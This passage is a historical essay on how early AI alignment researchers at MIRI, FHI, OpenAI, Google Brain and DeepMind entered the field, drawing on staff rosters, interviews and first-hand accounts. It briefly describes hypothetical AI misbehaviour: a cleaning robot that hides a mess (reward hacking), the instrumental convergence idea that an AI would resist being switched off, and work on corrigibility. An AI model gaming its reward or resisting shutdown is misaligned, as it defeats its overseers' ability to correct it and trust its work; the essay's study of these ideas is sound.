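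The replies surprised Hyvärinen because the book had the opposite effect on her. She gave up on it in 2019, finished it in 2021 and told friends that she now took AI risk "way less seriously". One passage that put her off suggests an AI might work out good values by simulating alien AIs elsewhere in the multiverse. She much preferred Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which connected the problem to existing technology, though it did not fully convince her either.

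She had also asked people around her what they had read before they became convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought the subject was important and had started reading for that reason. If this is typical, people may name a book as the deciding influence when it mainly gave them arguments for what they already believed.

A friend of hers who researched algorithms read both books and reacted in much the same way. He found *Superintelligence* "a bit nuts" and thought Russell was clearly sensible, but he decided the field was too strange and stayed out of it.

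## First-hand accounts from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Informal samples like Nonlinear's and Hyvärinen's can easily support the story the person choosing them expected. A safer method is to list the people who worked at an institution and ask how each got there. The list includes people whose stories don't fit the popular accounts and people who later left the field. It also shows how many have no published story. The same method works for AI companies and university departments. It needs more than one institution, though, because everyone on a single list passed the same employer's hiring process.

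### MIRI's researchers

Besides Yudkowsky, at least seventeen people did research for MIRI or accepted a research post there between 2013 and 2019. Most of the details in the table come from MIRI's announcements of new staff (2015, 2017, 2018). The table includes Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy because MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits them with research, although MIRI had not listed either as research staff in August 2015.

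| Researcher | Hired | Earlier field | Earlier contact with MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benya Fallenstein | 2014 | Not stated | Four workshops |
| Nate Soares | 2014 | Economics and computer science, then Google | A workshop |
| Patrick LaVictoire | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, then applied machine learning | Not stated |
| Jessica Taylor | 2015 | Master's in computer science | Research in her spare time |
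| Andrew Critch | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics, then stock trading | Co-founded CFAR |
| Mihály Bárász | 2015, start postponed | Mathematics, then Google | Early workshops and a paper |
| Scott Garrabrant | 2015 | Doctorate in mathematics | Summer programme |
| Ryan Carey | 2016 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sam Eisenstat | 2017 | Mathematics, then machine learning at Google | Research with MIRI |
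| Marcello Herreshoff | 2017 | Mathematics, then Google | MIRI's first workshop and several papers |
| Abram Demski | After 2015 | Not stated | Papers with MIRI's staff |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Contributor by 2015 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buck Shlegeris | 2018 | Computer science, then software | Volunteer interviewing |
| Ben Weinstein-Raun | 2018 | Computer engineering, then self-driving cars | A workshop |
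| Edward Kmett | 2018 | Software | Not stated |
| James Payor | 2018 | Mathematics and computer science, then software | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger | 2019 | Internship at OpenAI | A paper with Garrabrant |

Twelve of the seventeen had worked with MIRI, attended its events or, in Critch's case, co-founded its partner CFAR before they got a research post. This partly reflects how MIRI hired, so it is weaker evidence for the community pathway than it seems. In a fundraising post that November, MIRI (2018) said it generally filled its theoretical posts with people it had got to know through LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, local study groups, visits and its summer programme. A mathematician who had first heard of AI risk from a professor would usually still have needed some contact with the community to get the job.

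MIRI searched more widely for engineers. In 2018 it told applicants that they needed about the ability of a very good Google programmer, but no doctorate, machine learning background or research experience. Kmett and Payor both joined during this search. MIRI (2018) introduced Kmett as a prolific developer in the programming language Haskell, and Payor had spent three years at a software startup, according to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI still found some engineers through invitation-only workshops it ran with CFAR, and Weinstein-Raun got his job after attending one.

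Many of the people in the table had good alternatives to MIRI, and several could have had ordinary machine learning careers. Four had worked at Google, and Taylor turned down an offer from the company. All three of the doctorates MIRI mentioned were in mathematics, which suits an institute that worked mainly on the theory of reasoning.

The hiring notices contain much less about how these people first heard of the problem. MIRI wrote them partly for donors, and published the 2015 notice on the last day of a fundraiser that had brought in $543,373. It had more reason to mention a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad than a blog someone had read at nineteen. A search turned up only four first-hand accounts, by Soares, Taylor, Shlegeris and Hubinger. Some of the other thirteen may have told their stories in a podcast or a comment thread, but their first exposure is left blank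 here.

### Four accounts of joining MIRI

Soares wrote his account, *On saving the world*, while still an engineer at Google, so he was describing recent events. As a teenager he learned how the American government worked, thought it badly designed and decided to find something better. He went to college in Washington to study politics, switched to economics, and also took computer science so he could earn a living. After college he spent his evenings on a book about reforming government and a website about thinking clearly.

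While researching the website, he kept finding articles on LessWrong that made his points better than he had. He was slow to read the rest, and he had not considered that their author might have a more urgent project than his. Eventually he understood the importance of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. He was already convinced that societies are bad at solving problems that require people to coordinate, and he concluded that AI was a more pressing problem than government.

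Soares had learned of AI risk from Yudkowsky's writing and expected to be biased towards Yudkowsky's view. To correct for this, he spent many months working out from scratch which problem mattered most. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. He worked through much of its list of recommended courses in time for a workshop that December. The following March, MIRI's director announced his appointment in *One medical expansion of MIRI* (Muehlhauser, 2014).

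In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares recalled that he "saw this bullet coming back in 2012". The two dates are compatible if he first became worried in 2012 and finished his rethinking in 2013. He is the clearest case on the list of someone who entered through LessWrong at nearly every stage. He learned about the problem on the site, which also did the most to persuade him, and MIRI told him what to study and then hired him. But he got his general technical training at a university and at Google.

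In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor described why she joined MIRI. When she finished her master's degree at Stanford, she had offers from MIRI and from Google, where she would have done machine learning research. She had also considered a doctorate. MIRI paid less, but she thought alignment was probably much more important than whatever she would do at Google. She was also drawn to the people, who were smart and ambitious and used ideas from Yudkowsky's essays to make decisions about their lives.

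Most of Taylor's essay is about the harm, including to mental health, that she and others suffered in the circle around MIRI and CFAR. She therefore had little reason to make her decision to join sound better than it was, which makes the favourable part of her account more believable. She left in 2017, so a survey of MIRI's staff two years later would not have included her.

Taylor and Soares both said they had reached many of the ideas in Yudkowsky's essays on their own. Taylor's included the view that something is a mind because of how it functions, whatever it is made of. This supports the suspicion that LessWrong attracted people who already thought in a certain way. But Soares also wrote that existential risk had never crossed his mind before. He seems to have taken it seriously because he agreed with the essays about other things and so trusted them. For him, at least, the site did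 more than attract people already worried about AI.

Buck Shlegeris entered the field through effective altruism. By his own account, he had been earning to give and decided by 2017 that he should work on important problems directly. He left Triplebyte, the startup where he was the first employee, and began studying machine learning. MIRI offered him a job, but he first spent a month on trial at OpenAI with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had attended MIRI's first workshop. OpenAI suggested he learn more machine learning and reapply, and he accepted MIRI's offer.

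Shlegeris said that he joined MIRI without a strong understanding of why its research made sense. He relied mostly on his high opinion of Soares and Yudkowsky, and on his belief that his functional programming experience and ability to help with recruiting would be especially useful there. An interviewer who asked only why he found AI risk convincing would have missed much of the reason he joined.

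Hubinger had also worked with Christiano, as an intern at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI* (Hubinger), he said he chose MIRI because it would be the easiest and most convenient place to continue his research. He was already an alignment researcher by then, so his being on MIRI's staff list is not evidence that MIRI brought him into the field.

### FHI's researchers

The two fullest histories of FHI are Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). Sandberg was one of FHI's longest-serving researchers and warned that his account would be neither complete nor unbiased. Ough interviewed Sandberg, Bostrom and others for the chapter, which is from a book about people who try to prevent catastrophes.

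The people who worked on AI at FHI included Bostrom, Sandberg, Eric Drexler, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey, Owain Evans and Allan Dafoe. According to Ough, the first three were Extropians, members of an online community of transhumanists. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies, minds and lifespans far beyond their present limits. Yudkowsky was also a member and often corresponded with Bostrom, who had joined in the 1990s.

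Bostrom and Sandberg also had academic careers. Bostrom studied philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI at Gothenburg, then did postgraduate work in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. By 2001 he was writing that machine intelligence might threaten humanity's future, and by 2003 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience when he came to Oxford for an interview in July 2005. He explained some neuroscience to the philosophers, showed that he could design websites, and started at FHI in January 2006.

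It would therefore be misleading to class these two as only philosophers and scientists or only transhumanists. The mailing lists gave them an interest that few universities supported, and their degrees allowed Oxford to employ them. Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, joined them in 2011. Ough does not say which of the Extropians first worried about AI or who persuaded whom. Yudkowsky was at first excited by the possibilities of AI and only later came to fear it.

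The other four have no recorded connection to the Extropians. According to the biography in the University of Saskatchewan's *Models of AI Safety*, Armstrong took a doctorate in mathematics at Oxford, worked on geometry in Vienna and then on computational biochemistry at a company. He was already working on alignment before he became a research fellow at FHI in 2011. His first technical report for the institute, from 2010, dealt with ways to make an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world. The interviewer Nikola Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, described his career as a move from "hard science into futurism".

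Evans entered the field through philosophy but had some background in machine learning. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Evans, 2020) lists a first degree in philosophy and mathematics from Columbia and a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, where one of his two supervisors worked on machine learning. He went straight from MIT to FHI in 2015 and later did machine learning research on learning human preferences. Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, so a count of technical researchers would exclude him. Sandberg says only that FHI hired Dewey in 2012 as a technical AI safety researcher.

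Bostrom and Sandberg mostly describe how they got to Oxford and say little about what first made them worry about AI. Armstrong and Evans could have read *Overcoming Bias* for years and had no reason to mention it on an academic CV. How these four first encountered the field is unknown, as it is for thirteen of the seventeen at MIRI.

### How the two institutes were connected

Contact between the two groups continued after the Extropian years. In November 2006, FHI helped start *Overcoming Bias* as a group blog. It later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, then wrote a paper with Bostrom on the ethics of AI. Ough saw the paper as a sign that Yudkowsky's ideas were entering academia, where he had never held a post.

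By the mid-2010s the two institutes were also doing technical research together. In 2015 Armstrong wrote "Corrigibility" with Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, about how to build an AI that will let people correct it or switch it off. That year the Future of Life Institute awarded Evans $227,212 to develop algorithms that learn what people want even when people behave irrationally. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, he was to do the work with Jessica Taylor.

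Younger researchers also moved between the groups. In late 2018 Hubinger was writing a paper with Garrabrant and three others, two of whom, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse, appear in a photograph of an AI safety discussion at FHI in January of that year. Someone who learned about the alignment problem at FHI could therefore be working with MIRI's staff within the year.

### A separate route or the academic side of one network

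FHI can reasonably be considered a separate route into the field. The Oxford Martin School, founded with a donation from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, provided about 60 percent of FHI's money from 2005 to 2016. Another 20 percent came from Amlin, a reinsurance company, and the remaining 20 percent came from private donors. FHI therefore depended much less than MIRI on people interested in AI risk.

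The institute also differed in its work and hiring rules. The European Union funded its first major project, which was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI safety became a main subject only around 2010. Sandberg had been interested in AI for years when he joined in 2006, before the institute moved towards AI safety. He writes that early staff felt they had to produce papers other academics could understand, and that some appointment panels included members of outside faculties. Yudkowsky, who had left school to teach himself, would have found it hard to get through such a panel, whereas his own institute required no degree.

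FHI's academic setting gave it contacts that MIRI would have struggled to make. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke at FHI's 2011 conference on machine intelligence, and Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another Oxford conference in 2013. AI researchers doubted that AI safety contained any real science, so FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences, where computer scientists who would never have read LessWrong could come across the subject in a familiar format.

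One reason to treat FHI as the academic side of a single network is that Bostrom, Sandberg, Drexler and Yudkowsky had belonged to the same online community before LessWrong existed. Sandberg says FHI formalised many discussions already under way in the small AI safety community. He gives two examples, both central to Bostrom's argument: the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, that almost any goal would lead it to seek resources and resist being switched off.

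On this view, FHI put the network's ideas into a form that universities would accept, while MIRI kept developing them without that constraint. In his speech announcing the appointments of Soares and Fallenstein, Muehlhauser told his guests that MIRI would help promote Bostrom's forthcoming book, which he called by far the most comprehensive analysis of the problem. This fits the view, since an organisation would be unlikely to promote a rival's book.

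The second reading is right about where FHI came from. FHI's founders and most important ideas on AI belonged to the same network as the Singularity Institute, so a history of ideas would be wrong to present the two as independent discoveries. The reading is less convincing as a description of how people entered the field. Oxford paid for jobs that the network could not have funded, selected people by academic standards, and introduced the subject to academics who had no reason to visit LessWrong. Armstrong and Evans may have entered this way, but showing that would take evidence that neither was already part of the network. The roster is stronger evidence that FHI gave people a separate route to employment than that it separately introduced them to the subject.

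### What *Superintelligence* added

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew until it replaced the rest. He circulated an early manuscript at FHI's conference in January 2011, and an FHI study group discussed later drafts and produced papers. FHI hired Armstrong and Dewey during these years, so the project probably helped create jobs in alignment before the book was published.

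*Superintelligence* gave people the whole argument in one volume, though much of it was already available. Bostrom had set out the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses in a 2012 journal article, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for much longer. But Yudkowsky's case was spread over a long series of essays, many on subjects that seemed unrelated to AI. Soares recognised this as a deliberate attempt to prepare readers for a conclusion they would otherwise reject. It worked on him, but only after he had put off reading most of the essays.

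Because Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's argument was also easier to use in a university. A doctoral student could cite the book in a thesis or give it to a sceptical supervisor who might have ignored a link to a forum. The book had this advantage whether or not Bostrom's argument was better than Yudkowsky's. It could give even someone who had first read about AI risk on LessWrong a respectable way to raise the subject at work.

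The book also reached many more people. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly. Sam Altman, then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee on the dangers of future technologies. Some of these readers could pay for research or start organisations that employed researchers, though they were not going to become alignment researchers.

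Money soon followed, including a donation from Musk that Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Musk provided most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, from which FHI's researchers received $1.8 million and MIRI $299,310. No one can say how much of this the book caused, since machine learning was also improving quickly and drawing attention to AI. Sandberg, however, dates the large rise in FHI's funding to the book's success.

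MIRI likewise attributed the growing interest in its work in 2015 to the response to *Superintelligence* and to a Future of Life Institute conference. It had its most successful fundraiser up to then and doubled its core research team. Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant joined that year.

None of this shows that the book persuaded the people at MIRI and FHI. Soares and Fallenstein joined MIRI before it came out, and Bostrom was still writing it when Armstrong and Dewey joined FHI. Taylor had worked with MIRI for months before it hired her, and Garrabrant had attended its summer programme. For people already this close to the field, the book probably mattered most because it helped fund their salaries. The influence of its arguments is easier to see among people who trained and worked elsewhere, such as Alex Turner.

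## First-hand accounts from OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind

MIRI could hire mathematicians it had met at workshops, but AI companies needed people who could build and train neural networks. Anyone who entered alignment through machine learning alone should therefore be easiest to find at these companies. Many of the early researchers there belong to one of two groups. Six people wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Another eight worked at DeepMind or OpenAI and were early to do safety research: Shane Legg, Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Geoffrey Irving, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler.

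The stories and totals below cover eight of these fourteen people. They leave out Schulman, Mané, Krakovna, Everitt, Ortega and Irving, who may have described elsewhere how they entered the field.

### Shane Legg and a route older than LessWrong

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and later led its technical safety team. In 2023 he told TIME that he was working as a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a 1999 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He then put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 percent, and he has never changed that forecast. He took it seriously enough to return to university, and in 2003, six years before LessWrong opened, he began a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, with a thesis titled "Machine Super Intelligence".

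Legg therefore went from reading a popular book about the future to pursuing a research degree in AI. But he was describing when he formed his forecast, and people can expect human-level AI without fearing it. By 2011 he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He had also received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute. The original institute opened in 2000, so he could have encountered its ideas at about the same time as Kurzweil's, but he credited the book.

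Legg later introduced other people to the subject. In job interviews, he would bring up how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can, might arrive and what risks it could pose. He wanted to see how applicants reacted, since many people found such talk "completely bonkers". An engineer who applied to DeepMind because of its game-playing programs could have first heard about AI risk in one of these interviews. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future.

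### Jan Leike's online reading

In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike says he became interested in AGI and its safety around 2012. He was taking a master's degree, wondering what to do with his career and reading "a whole bunch of stuff online". He worked on software verification, which uses mathematics to check that a program meets its specification.

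He then came across AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes and takes a weighted average of their predictions. It then searches all possible sequences of actions for the one with the highest expected reward. No one could run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider, but people can prove theorems about it. Leike liked this because in 2012 it was unclear how anyone would build AGI, and a general theory might hold whatever the method. He took his doctorate under Hutter, who had also supervised Legg.

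Leike did part of his doctorate in collaboration with MIRI. AIXI assumes that a computer program could simulate its surroundings, but no program can simulate AIXI, so AIXI can't properly model a world that contains another agent like it. Leike and his collaborators devised a variant that can, and showed that such agents eventually learn to predict one another. After his doctorate, he was briefly a postdoctoral researcher at FHI before joining DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours.

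Leike changed methods when deep learning began to succeed. DeepMind had published a system that learned to play Atari games, and then its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Leike concluded that AGI might well come from this kind of system. Theorists could prove very little about such systems, and the simplest version of the approach fails even on some problems with only two possible states. But researchers could build agents and run experiments on them, so he put most of his theoretical tools aside.

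Leike didn't name the sites he had been reading. LessWrong is a reasonable guess, because few other people were writing about AGI safety in 2012, but he could equally have been reading Hutter's or Legg's work. His account is good evidence that he cared about the problem before he did any AI research, but much weaker evidence that he was reading LessWrong.

### Two doctoral students with community ties

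Christiano and Steinhardt both took standard doctorates at leading universities while they were active among rationalists and effective altruists.

In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano says he came to AI "many years ago" through ethics. He thought that larger numbers of people matter more and that future populations could be enormous, so he asked what could change the long-run course of civilisation. His answers included extinction and a lasting change in whose values shape the world. The most likely cause of such a change seemed to be people handing decisions over to AI systems with different goals. He only later looked closely at how developers build AI and decided that the technical problem was real.

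In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano mentions an early piece that he thought might amuse "the LW crowd" (LessWrong readers). It was a by-product of his work in theoretical computer science. He wasn't proud of it and didn't know whether it had helped him meet anyone. He made his first major attempt at alignment research about a year later. He also spent three to six months teaching himself machine learning, which he found useful for getting started.

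By May 2015, while still a student at Berkeley, Paul Christiano was well enough known for a funder to consult him about the risks of AI, according to Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). Filan, introducing him on a podcast, says he finished his doctorate in 2017 and then went to OpenAI. He was also a research associate at FHI and co-founded SPARC, a summer camp on rationality and mathematics for secondary school students.

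Steinhardt's doctorate was closer to the practical side of the field. On his Stanford page, he described his main interest as designing machine learning algorithms that are reliable and easy for people to reason about. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a 2012 fellow, so he probably began the doctorate around then.

He also taught at SPARC, a camp for teenagers with roots in the community. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, the camp held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk in 2016 and 2017. Steinhardt taught machine learning, and Christiano's classes included "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding". Around the same time, the two also helped write a technical paper for machine learning researchers.

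None of these sources describes Steinhardt's first exposure to AI alignment. He was in contact with MIRI by about the second year of his doctorate, which is too close to the start of it to show whether he came to machine learning or the community first.

### An argument with MIRI in 2013

On 27 October 2013, Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, to discuss the institute's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy. MIRI (2014) described its three guests as members of the effective altruism community.

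According to the transcript MIRI published (2014), Karnofsky opened the meeting by saying that he often talked to Amodei and Steinhardt about what they thought MIRI was doing wrong. Both clearly knew the institute's work well by then and disagreed with much of it. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that maximizes smiling faces instead of human happiness and ends up filling the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found that kind of failure implausible. Steinhardt also thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI.

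Amodei and Steinhardt also disagreed with Yudkowsky about recruitment. They thought a description in plain English was enough to get academics started, because academics are trained to turn a problem into mathematics once they understand it. Yudkowsky said he treasured people who could do that but would not rely on finding them. He thought MIRI had to solve half or even 80 percent of a problem before it could give the problem to outsiders.

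Steinhardt returned to the subject with Muehlhauser in January 2014. In the summary by MIRI (2014), he says that cultural distance might be a bigger obstacle for the institute than the difficulty of its arguments. He would start with the damage that badly engineered systems do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about it.

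A later profile, Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), presents Amodei as a scientist who came to AI through biology. After his father died of a rare illness in 2006, he moved from theoretical physics to biology and studied the retina at Princeton. At Stanford he worked on proteins in and around tumours, and decided that biology was too complex for human researchers to understand without help. AI seemed to him the only technology that could help. He joined the Chinese company Baidu in November 2014, then Google Brain, and in 2016 OpenAI. According to the profile, he became interested in safety at Google.

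But Amodei had been discussing AI safety strategy with MIRI at least a year before he joined Baidu. The 2014 documents are better evidence of this because they date from the time, while the line about Google is a journalist's summary written twelve years after the meeting. The two accounts may still be compatible. Amodei could have known the argument in 2013, found MIRI's version unconvincing, and become much more worried once he saw how quickly the technology was improving. In that case, his first known contact with the problem came through the community, and his work at Google may have been the deciding influence.

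### Chris Olah's dinner

Olah knew some of the same people but seems to have come to machine learning separately. He had left university in Toronto to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked, and he chose 3D printers.

In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalls a dinner in 2012 or 2013 with his friend Amodei and with Karnofsky. Karnofsky had met Amodei because Amodei was giving an alarming share of his student income to GiveWell. Olah explained how free design software for 3D printers might help end scarcity. Karnofsky doubted that the project was valuable, but said it seemed a good way to build skills.

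Olah says he became interested in machine learning because Michael Nielsen, whom he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and tried out the material in a seminar. He says Karnofsky did not suggest the field. Olah became obsessed with the fact that neural networks can do things no programmer knows how to code, and that nobody knew what was happening inside them. Nielsen treated him almost like a graduate student for six months or a year. After giving a talk at Google, Olah became an intern at Google Brain and remained one for two years.

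Olah now studies the inside of neural networks partly for safety reasons, but he says he also simply wants to know how they work. When he describes how he got to Google Brain, he talks about curiosity and doesn't mention AI risk. He may plausibly have heard about AI risk early through his friendship with Amodei, but the one conversation he describes was about printers.

### Two engineers who left their doctorates

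Olsson and Ziegler both studied computer science at MIT and left doctoral programmes. They told their stories to Wiblin and Harris in *PhD or programming?* (2018), a few months after Leike recommended a doctorate on the same podcast.

Olsson spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work slow and solitary. She expected that going back to software would mean a dull job at a company she didn't care about. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder she knew slightly from MIT, and learned that OpenAI was hiring software engineers. The reasons she gave for wanting the job included pay, prestige and the rise of deep learning. She also had many friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she wanted to see what people at OpenAI were saying about it.

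She first heard of the alignment problem from friends, though she didn't say whether they were effective altruists or rationalists, and she got her job at OpenAI through an acquaintance. There she was struck by how few people anywhere were thinking very seriously about the long term, which inspired her to steer her career towards it. The job itself seems to have been the deciding factor.

Ziegler said he came to AI safety through effective altruism. He heard more and more about it over the years and became convinced that AI would be very important. As an undergraduate he did research in software verification, helping to prove that a file system would never lose data. He got into a machine learning doctoral programme at Stanford with almost no background in the field, and went on leave after two weeks. He felt he had too much to catch up on and no research plan of his own, and a genetic test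 had wrongly suggested that he had a heart condition.

After some time off, Ziegler spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. Josh Achiam, a researcher on its safety team, had made a list of about fifty key papers on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by rewarding them. Ziegler and a housemate read one or two a day and rebuilt the systems described in a handful of them. OpenAI and MIRI both offered him a job, and he chose OpenAI.

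Ziegler prepared very differently from Nate Soares, who had worked through MIRI's list of courses in mathematics and logic five years earlier. Effective altruism motivated Ziegler, but his reading list consisted of machine learning papers that he could have studied without having heard of AI risk.

### Machine learning first or community first

The table lists each of the eight researchers' earliest known contact with the problem, or with people discussing it, beside their first doctorate or job in machine learning. For Legg, the contact listed is with the idea of human-level AI.

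| Researcher | Earliest known contact | First doctorate or job in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Kurzweil's book, between 1999 and 2003 | Doctorate, 2003 |
| Leike | Online reading, about 2012 | Doctorate, soon afterwards |
| Christiano | Ethics and writing for LessWrong readers, by about 2015 | OpenAI, about 2017 |
| Steinhardt | Talks with Karnofsky and MIRI, by 2013 | Doctorate, about 2012 |
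| Amodei | Talks with Karnofsky and MIRI, by 2013 | Baidu, 2014 |
| Olah | Friendship with Amodei, by 2013 | Google Brain, by 2015 |
| Olsson | Worried friends, before she joined OpenAI | OpenAI, by 2018 |
| Ziegler | Effective altruism, as a student | Two weeks of a doctorate, then OpenAI in 2018 |

There is a good case that these people came through machine learning. All eight spent time at OpenAI, Google Brain or DeepMind, and Legg, Leike and Steinhardt had doctorates in AI. Their work also looked like other machine learning research. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg and Amodei, with two others, wrote "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences", a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper. Ziegler described one of its experiments, in which people watched pairs of clips of a simulated leg hopping and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After a few hundred choices, the system had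 learned to recognize a backflip. This worked better than trying to write a formula for one, and it did not require having read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

Progress in machine learning also affected when people joined and what they did. Leike changed methods because of AlphaGo and the Atari results, and Olsson joined OpenAI partly because deep learning was booming. Amodei and Steinhardt had heard MIRI's arguments directly from Yudkowsky and rejected several of them. Their research is hard to describe as an extension of MIRI's work, because they thought MIRI's approach was wrong.

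The argument that the community drew these researchers into the field depends on when they encountered it. Six of the eight had come across the possibility of human-level AI, or worries about it, before their first doctorate or job in machine learning. The order is unclear for the other two, Steinhardt and Olah. Three of the six (Christiano, Amodei and Ziegler) are known to have had ties to LessWrong, MIRI or effective altruism by then. Leike and Olsson would bring the count to five if his reading and her friends came from the same community. The sixth, Legg, started with a book by someone outside it.

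None of the eight is known to have first learned of the problem from a machine learning course, supervisor or paper. Steinhardt or Olah may have, as may any of the six people left out. Even if Steinhardt and Olah both did, most of the eight would still have first learned of it elsewhere.

These accounts probably favour the community because of where most of them were given. Four of the eight people spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast and a fifth on the Future of Life Institute's. Both organisations want more people to work on AI risk and tend to invite guests they already know.

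The arguments for machine learning and for the community can both be right, because the first is mostly about training and jobs and the second is mostly about first exposure. They conflict only over which influence was decisive, and the evidence on that question is the weakest. Christiano and Ziegler seem to have made up their minds before they worked in machine learning. Olsson seems to have done so afterwards, and Amodei may have too. The other four did not make clear when they decided.

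### "Concrete Problems" as a way in

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five ways in which a machine learning system can do harm that its designers did not intend. The authors illustrate them with a cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because going straight through it is faster (negative side effects).
- It hides a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking).
- It has to decide which objects to throw away, but can't ask its owner about every one (scalable oversight).
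- It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learns to clean offices and then behaves dangerously on a factory floor (distributional shift).

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five problems in terms the field already used, and suggested experiments that a student could run on existing systems. A researcher could accept all five as real without having any opinion about superintelligence. This approach was close to what Amodei and Steinhardt had recommended to MIRI in 2013, when they said that academics could formalise a problem once someone had explained it clearly. It also resembled Steinhardt's plan to start from badly engineered systems.

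*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had good reason to avoid speculation. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalled watching four White House symposia on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that the talks should deal only with short-term issues. A year later, jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, summarised Amodei's view that the most valuable safety research also helps with today's problems, and that people can work on it productively in the same way as on any other part of machine learning.

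Before 2016, someone who wanted to work on alignment usually had to accept an unusual argument about the future and then find the few people who took it seriously. After "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out that year, a doctoral student could choose reward hacking as a thesis topic, cite a paper by six authors with ties to Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and publish at an ordinary conference. A supervisor might still have thought the topic unimportant but would have recognised it as machine learning.

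The field did move in this direction. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano said that each major conference now had a few papers aimed very explicitly at getting AI to do what people want, where there had recently been none or one. In late 2018, Olsson told listeners that parts of the field were ready for ordinary engineers. OpenAI's safety team then had about six members and had just advertised a job for a software engineer with no machine learning experience. But other things also changed in those years, including the available funding and the success of deep learning, so the shift can't be credited to the paper alone.

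Evidence that anyone entered the field because of the paper is hard to find. Of the eight, only Olsson and Ziegler could have done so, since four others co-wrote it and Legg and Leike were interested in the field years before it came out. Neither Olsson nor Ziegler mentioned it when explaining how they got started. None of the eleven researchers interviewed in 2022 named it as a first exposure or deciding influence either. The closest case is Ethan Perez, whose deciding influence was a later technical paper, "AI Safety via Debate", by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

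People who started from the paper and never joined the community would also be missing from most of the surveys. The people who wrote the four safety papers at the main machine learning conferences in 2019 that had no known link to a safety organisation or funder would be good to ask.

Even researchers who name "Concrete Problems" as their first exposure to the field may have found it through the community, perhaps from a podcast, because the community did a lot to publicise it. Conn's interview was for the Future of Life Institute, and 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) also discusses the paper.

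The paper also made it harder to say who counts as an alignment researcher. When Olsson spoke to Wiblin, she was working at Google Brain on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. She said that many researchers were already working on them with an agreed set of questions and tools, and that early doctoral students could join in. She saw the work as practice for making more powerful systems reliable. A colleague with no interest in advanced AI could have published the same experiments, so a reader couldn't tell from their papers alone which of them was an alignment researcher.

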